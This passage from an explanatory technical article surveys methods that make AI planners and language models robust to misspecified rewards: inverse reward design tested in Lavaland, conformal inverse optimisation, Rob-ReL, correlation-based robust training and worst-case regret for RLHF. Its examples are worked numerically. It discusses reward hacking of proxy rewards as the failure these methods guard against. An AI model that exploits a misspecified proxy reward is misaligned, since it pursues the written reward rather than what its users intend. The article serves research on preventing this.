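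P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the written reward is known, and β again measures how reliable the engineer is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the engineer could have written, each with the training behaviour it produces.

Z(w) keeps weights from looking likely merely because they raise the reward of every path. In the dry kitchen, the robot takes route B, with features (7, 7, 10). With β = 1 and no Z(w), the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) would be about 400 times as likely as (0.2, 0.2, 0), because dryness adds 6 to B's reward. But dryness adds 6 to A and C too, so Z(w) grows by the same factor, and the two sets of weights stay equally likely if they started that way. The robot is therefore as unsure about dryness as before.

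Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the engineer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. They either draw a finite sample of rewards, or treat the training behaviour as if the engineer had demonstrated it β times and infer the reward from those demonstrations.

To plan, the robot samples several weight vectors from this distribution and looks for the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. This resembles the max-min step in the post-processing proposal, but it produces a path instead of a new estimate and has no separate objective for preserving the training reward. It is also less sensitive to small errors in the engineer's reward, which make the true weights less probable here but can exclude them altogether from a strict feasible set.

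### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

The experiment has four versions. In the simplest, the robot has a feature for lava, but the training maps give no evidence about its weight, which is almost exactly the puddle problem. In another version, two sensors always agree in training, but in the test one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass.

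The remaining two versions have no lava feature. The robot instead receives 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The engineer, who has forgotten that lava exists, gives the target a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. In one version, the engineer fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the other, the engineer trains a classifier to recognise them and attaches the rewards to its output.

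When each terrain had its own feature, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava that it could have entered by taking the reward literally. The results were similar when the robot planned from the raw numbers, even though no one had told it that lava was possible. Every method did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot was often misled because there was a good chance that the classifier would label at least one lava cell as the target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference problem because the training behaviour came from plans based on the classifier's output, which is not a linear function of the raw numbers. It had to find a linear reward that matched this behaviour and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

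Lavaland tests transfer directly, since the test maps contain something that was missing in training. But no real engineers took part; the researchers drew the written rewards at random in the versions with terrain features and fixed them in the others. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the set of rewards it considers includes a reasonable approximation to the true one.

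They acknowledge that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as unfamiliar bad ones, such as lava.

### Sampling and the worst case

Taking the worst-case weights separately at each step of a path was substantially more robust in Lavaland than using one set of weights for the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect their sampling is the reason. The per-step version can use a different sample to penalise each terrain, but the whole-path version needs a single sample that penalises them all.

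Suppose the robot draws 20 weight vectors, and each vector has an independent 10% chance of heavily penalising each of two unfamiliar terrains. The sample then has a 77% chance of containing heavy penalties for both terrains, possibly in different vectors, but only an 18% chance of containing a vector that heavily penalises both.

With an exact feasible set, such as the one with three corners in the dry kitchen, the planner can check every worst case without sampling. The per-step version would then lose this advantage but would still be more cautious. The Lavaland result is therefore a reason to sample more thoroughly, but not necessarily to prefer the per-step version in post-processing.

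Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the possible reference points for measuring reward. Training behaviour worked best, which they attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps.

### Uncertainty sets from past decisions

The size of the set determines how cautious the robot is. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, choose the size from data. Inverse optimisation estimates the unknown numbers in a decision problem from people's past decisions. Their motivating example is a ride-hailing company that suggests routes to drivers, who judge each suggestion by their own sense of the roads.

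A single estimate can fail badly even with unlimited data. In one example, the available plans include (0, 1), (100, 0) and every mixture of the two, where the numbers are amounts of two costs that matter equally. People's perceptions of the costs vary, and a common estimation method produces weights under which all these plans tie. A planner that picks among them at random has an average regret of 35. A planner that instead minimises the worst-case cost over a range of weights around the same estimate picks (0, 1), the best plan.

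Their method works as follows:

1. Split the past decisions into a training set and a validation set.
2. Fit one weight vector to the training set.
3. For each validation decision, find the smallest angle between this vector and any weights that would make the decision optimal.
4. Choose an angle α that covers the desired share γ of the validation decisions.
5. In a new problem, pick the plan with the lowest worst-case cost over all weights within α of the estimate.

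With 99 validation decisions and γ set to 90%, α is the 90th smallest of the angles.

The guarantee assumes that the past decisions and the next one are independent draws from the same population of people and problems. With probability at least γ, the set then contains some weights that make the next person's decision optimal. Lin and colleagues also bound regret for the case where the set always contains such weights. Average regret is at most

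(2 − 2 cos 2α + η + σ) · μ* + (η + σ) · μ_robust

Here η is the largest distance between two weight vectors of length 1 that explain the same decision, and σ limits how far people's average perception can be from the true weights. The two μ terms measure how strongly the costs of the best plan and the robust plan respond to changes in the weights. A wider angle makes the plans safer against unusual users but loosens the bound, as does a larger η. In the dry kitchen, weights that ignore dryness and weights that count only dryness can both explain the choice of B. These two vectors are at right angles, so η is at least 1.41, and it cannot exceed 2.

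The calibration can also miss the puddle problem. Suppose all the past decisions are choices of B in dry kitchens and the fitted estimate is (0.5, 0.5, 0). This estimate already explains every decision, so every angle is 0 and α is 0. The planner therefore considers only this weight vector and sends the robot through the water. The guarantee still holds, because it covers further decisions in the same kind of dry kitchen. The set is wide when people's decisions disagree with the estimate, whereas inverse reward design produces cautious plans for any part of the reward that the training environment did not determine.

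Lin and colleagues simulated 1,000 people. Each person perceived the true parameters multiplied by random factors between 0.5 and 2, plus noise. One task was to find the shortest route through a network with 120 unknown costs, and the other was to pack items of unknown value within a weight limit. Both methods had the same amount of data.

| Task | Reduction in regret, true parameters | Reduction in regret, as people perceived it |
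|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 20–30% | 15–23% |
| Packing | 40–57% | 14–20% |

The ranges come from varying γ. Each test problem in the route task had its own start and destination, so the instances were new, but they came from the same distribution as the training problems. Robust planning gave no benefit in the route task with only 160 past decisions, which were too few for both fitting and calibration. It took about half a second per decision, compared with a hundredth of a second for ordinary planning.

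### An interval for the difference between two policies

Lazzati and Metelli apply worst-case reasoning to the narrower question of how much better one policy is than another for the user. They present their algorithm, Rob-ReL, in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026).

The algorithm finds the smallest difference m and the largest difference M that any reward in the feasible set allows. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2. Finding m and M is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve reliably.

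In the wet kitchen, the dry route E's advantage over the wet route D is −1 at two corners of the feasible set and 10 at the third. The midpoint, 4.5, estimates the advantage with an error of at most 5.5. The true advantage is 5.6. E's largest regret is smaller than D's exactly when the midpoint is above zero, so choosing a route by the midpoint's sign also gives the minimax regret choice, which here is E.

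In Lazzati and Metelli's illustration, a simulated user called Alice likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. The algorithm estimates the difference in value to her between two policies on a road with these objects on it, one that always steers right and one that always steers left. It received one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons. These limited the difference to between −0.62 and 1.02, and the algorithm estimated it as 0.20, with a possible error of up to 0.82. The true value was 0.39. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

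The interval contains zero, so six pieces of feedback were not enough to determine even which policy Alice prefers. A single fitted reward would not have shown this uncertainty.

Real data add estimation error. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's error exceeds the worst-case minimum by at most a chosen amount ε. The guarantee requires at least one reward that satisfies all the feedback by a margin ξ. Their upper bound on the number of trajectories needed grows with 1/(ε²ξ²), so halving the margin can quadruple that number.

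The feedback can come from environments with different dynamics from the one where the two policies will run. Engineers could use Rob-ReL to compare the robot's old behaviour with a proposed replacement in a new building, as long as the states and actions stay the same. They would have to find the replacement some other way. Lazzati and Metelli list planning under new dynamics, with regret as the loss, among the uses of a learned reward, but Rob-ReL doesn't solve that problem. Unlike post-processing, it also doesn't return a new estimate for a planner.

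### Training against every correlated reward

An agent can also hedge against reward uncertainty while it is still learning how to act. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the agent has a proxy reward and a reference policy, an existing way of doing the task. They also assume that the unknown true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy over the reference policy's behaviour. They seek a new policy that does as well as possible under the worst reward consistent with these assumptions.

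We can see what the worst reward looks like by scaling both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Any candidate for the true reward is then

r · proxy + √(1 − r²) · remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst remainder penalises everything the new policy does differently from the reference, apart from the differences that the proxy already measures. The reward under this worst case is

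r · p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

Here p is the new policy's average proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions.

Liu and colleagues prove that the true reward improves on the reference by at least the amount in the formula, if the correlation is right and the new policy only does things that the reference policy sometimes does. Suppose r is 0.6 and the new policy earns a proxy reward of 1, one standard deviation above the reference. If χ² is 1.25, the guaranteed true reward is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, above the reference policy's 0. If χ² is 2, the guaranteed reward falls to −0.2, and improvement is no longer certain.

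This condition rules out the wet kitchen if the reference policy has never encountered water. The correlation then places no limit on the reward for driving through a puddle, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. This pushes the agent to keep to what the reference policy does, as in Lavaland.

The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering gridworld and language model training, with five random seeds each. In the pandemic task, the proxy reward omits political cost, which the true reward weights as heavily as infections. Liu and colleagues compared their policies with those from ORPO, an earlier method that optimises the proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Their policies had higher worst-case rewards than ORPO's and were competitive on the true reward.

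Some of this comparison favours their method. They trained it for the worst case at a given r, between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the task, and reported worst-case rewards at the same r. When a policy did something the reference policy had never done, they left those trajectories out of the worst-case figures and reported how common such behaviour was. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the unfamiliar situations that matter most for transfer. Part of the gain also came from better estimates of how far the new policy had moved from the reference, since ORPO improved too with the same estimation procedure.

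Liu and colleagues ran a broader, more informative test in the traffic and pandemic tasks. For each of several correlation levels, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards and averaged each policy's results over them. Their main method had the highest average and lowest variance over a wide range of levels. The reference policy did worst at every level, so the robust policies did not simply reproduce its behavior.

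This work keeps the environment fixed, unlike the post-processing proposal. It also trains a whole new policy, whereas the proposal would adjust a few weights.

### Worst-case regret for language models

When the available behaviours are answers to a prompt, hedging means spreading probability over several of them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two ways of doing this: standard robust optimisation, which maximises the worst-case reward, and the paper's own method, which minimises the worst-case regret.

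For a single prompt, let r̂ᵢ be the reward model's score for answer i and πᵢ the probability of giving that answer. In the version they use for training, the true scores can differ from r̂ by a total of at most δ across all the answers. The worst-case regret is

δ + (the largest value of r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − (the average score under π)

The worst case occurs when the reward model has underrated one answer by the full amount δ, and that answer already has a high score but the language model rarely gives it. Under the standard method, the whole error in the worst case falls on the answer that the language model gives most often, so the worst-case reward is the average score minus δ times that answer's probability.

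Take three answers with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0. The table gives the best probabilities for each method.

| Possible error δ | Minimising worst-case regret | Maximising worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 3 | 47%, 40%, 13% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Both methods rely on the reward model when errors are small. When errors are larger, the standard method spreads probability evenly over the answers it includes, regardless of their ranking. At δ = 3, it gives the worst answer as often as the best. The regret method still gives higher-scoring answers more probability, although it also approaches an even spread as δ becomes very large.

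Minimax regret is intractable in general, but Wang and colleagues make it manageable by solving the problem separately for each prompt, assuming the policy is flexible enough to treat every prompt independently. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can only approximate these solutions.

It is also impossible to list every possible answer, so the training algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt, as the existing algorithm GRPO does, and adds a bonus to the reward. The bonus comes from a smoothed version of the largest-value term and tends to protect high-scoring answers that the model gives too rarely. The reward model is likely to be less accurate as the language model moves away from its starting behaviour, so the assumed error δ can grow with that distance.

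In their benchmark, a stronger reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Training method | Highest true reward reached |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, with δ growing | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

These are peaks, and developers without access to the true reward wouldn't know when training had reached one. Wang and colleagues also assume that training and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so their result applies to harder optimisation on familiar kinds of prompts and doesn't show how the method would handle new kinds.

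### The price of caution

The score of 0.79 is the clearest evidence that planning for the worst-case reward can be too cautious, since ordinary PPO, which doesn't do this, reached 1.20. But the policies of Liu and colleagues also maximised a worst-case reward, and they did well on average. The results may differ because the methods allow different worst cases. In the language model experiment, the whole error can fall on whichever answer the model favours, so the method discourages favouring any answer. Liu and colleagues require the worst-case reward to correlate with the proxy, which limits the possible error more, at least for behaviour that the reference policy often shows.

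Using a smaller set of possible rewards can make worst-case planning less cautious, but this helps only if the set still contains something close to the true reward. Experiments by Lin and colleagues support using a smaller set. Performance improved quickly as γ, the share of past decisions covered, rose from 0 to 50%, then stayed level or became slightly worse. Liu and colleagues shrink their set by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, partly to avoid excessive caution. This version did best when the worst case was limited to such sums. When they evaluated it with features missing from training, it did worse, while the version without this assumption performed about the same as before.

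Another response is to use regret instead of reward, which accounts for what the cautious choice gives up. Suppose the alternative to the wet route D is a slow, slightly damp route with features (1, 1, 7). The feasible set is the one from the dry kitchen, and the average assumes weights of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

| Rule | D (9, 9, 0) | Slow route (1, 1, 7) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case reward | 0 | 1 | Slow route |
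| Lowest worst-case regret | 7 | 8 | D |
| Highest average reward | 6 | 3 | D |
| Half average, half worst-case reward | 3 | 2 | D |

Only max-min takes the slow route. This happens to be right for the actual user, for whom the slow route is worth 4.6 and D only 3.6, but it would be wrong for many other users.

The last row of the table is a compromise between the average and the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) proposed a method of this kind in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replacing the single worst case with the average over a small share of the worst cases. In the kitchen, the robot takes D whenever the overall average counts for more than a quarter of the total score. Someone has to choose that weight, and the average also requires probabilities for the possible rewards, which inverse reward design supplies. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because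 they have only a feasible set of rewards, without probabilities.

None of these rules can distinguish lava from the pot of gold when the robot has never seen either. Suppose the weight on any unfamiliar terrain is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. Entering either kind of cell then has a worst-case reward of −10 and an average reward of 0. The largest regret is 10 for entering and 10 for staying away. Each rule therefore rates lava and gold the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that solving problems like this will depend on asking the designer follow-up questions, and here a single answer about the new terrain would be enough.
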